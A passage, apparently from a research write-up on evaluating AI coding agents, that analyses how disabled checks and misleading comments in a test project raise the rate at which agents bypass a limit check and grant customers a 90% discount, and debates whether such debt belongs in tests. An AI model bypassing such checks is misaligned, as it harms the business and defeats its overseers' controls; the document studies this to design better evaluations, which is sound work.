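| Disabled check without the comment | 20% |
| Both checks active | 5% |

The comment accounts for 10 points and the disabled check for another 15. Neither can explain the remaining 5%, since those agents had no comment to misread or precedent to copy. If the debt never discourages an agent that would otherwise have bypassed the check, 25 of every 30 bypasses in the first version would not have happened without the debt.

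The control can't identify those 25 agents. They still cause harm, because customers get the 90% discount whatever the agent's reasoning. But with the control, researchers can avoid reporting a 30% rate of deliberate misconduct when most of those agents may have been copying their surroundings. The paired projects proposed earlier could include such a control with little extra work.

A builder could instead tell the agent that `check_limits` must approve every table. This would make a bypass much harder to excuse, but it would also give the agent an explicit rule that developers in many real projects never write down.

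### Should a test include these effects?

One objection is that this treats the effects of debt as a nuisance, when tests should measure them. Real agents work in projects with disabled checks and outdated comments. A clean sandbox makes agents look safer than they will be at work if such debt leads them to bypass more checks, and more dangerous if clutter hides opportunities to misbehave. The results on copied flaws support the objection, since an agent's record in a secure project would be a poor guide to what it writes in an insecure one.

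The objection is right if the aim is to predict how often something will go wrong in a certain kind of project. A company that wants to use an agent on a ten-year-old accounting system should test it on code like that, with all its debt. The objection is less convincing if the aim is to find out what a model does with an opportunity it has noticed. If an agent misses an opportunity in half of its runs, researchers can still see what it does in the other half, and a more capable model may miss it less often. As long as researchers record what the agent saw, they can use the same runs to report how often something went wrong overall and how often it did when the agent had noticed the opportunity.

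Anyone who accepts the objection also has to place the debt realistically. The copied flaws mattered mainly when they applied to the new task, so a test result could depend heavily on what is next to the code that the agent changes. A builder who puts a disabled check beside every opportunity for misconduct will learn what agents do in that situation, but not how often it arises in real projects. The counts of TODOs, dead code and clones don't provide that frequency either. To estimate it, researchers would have to count how many tasks from real projects lead the agent past a disabled check.
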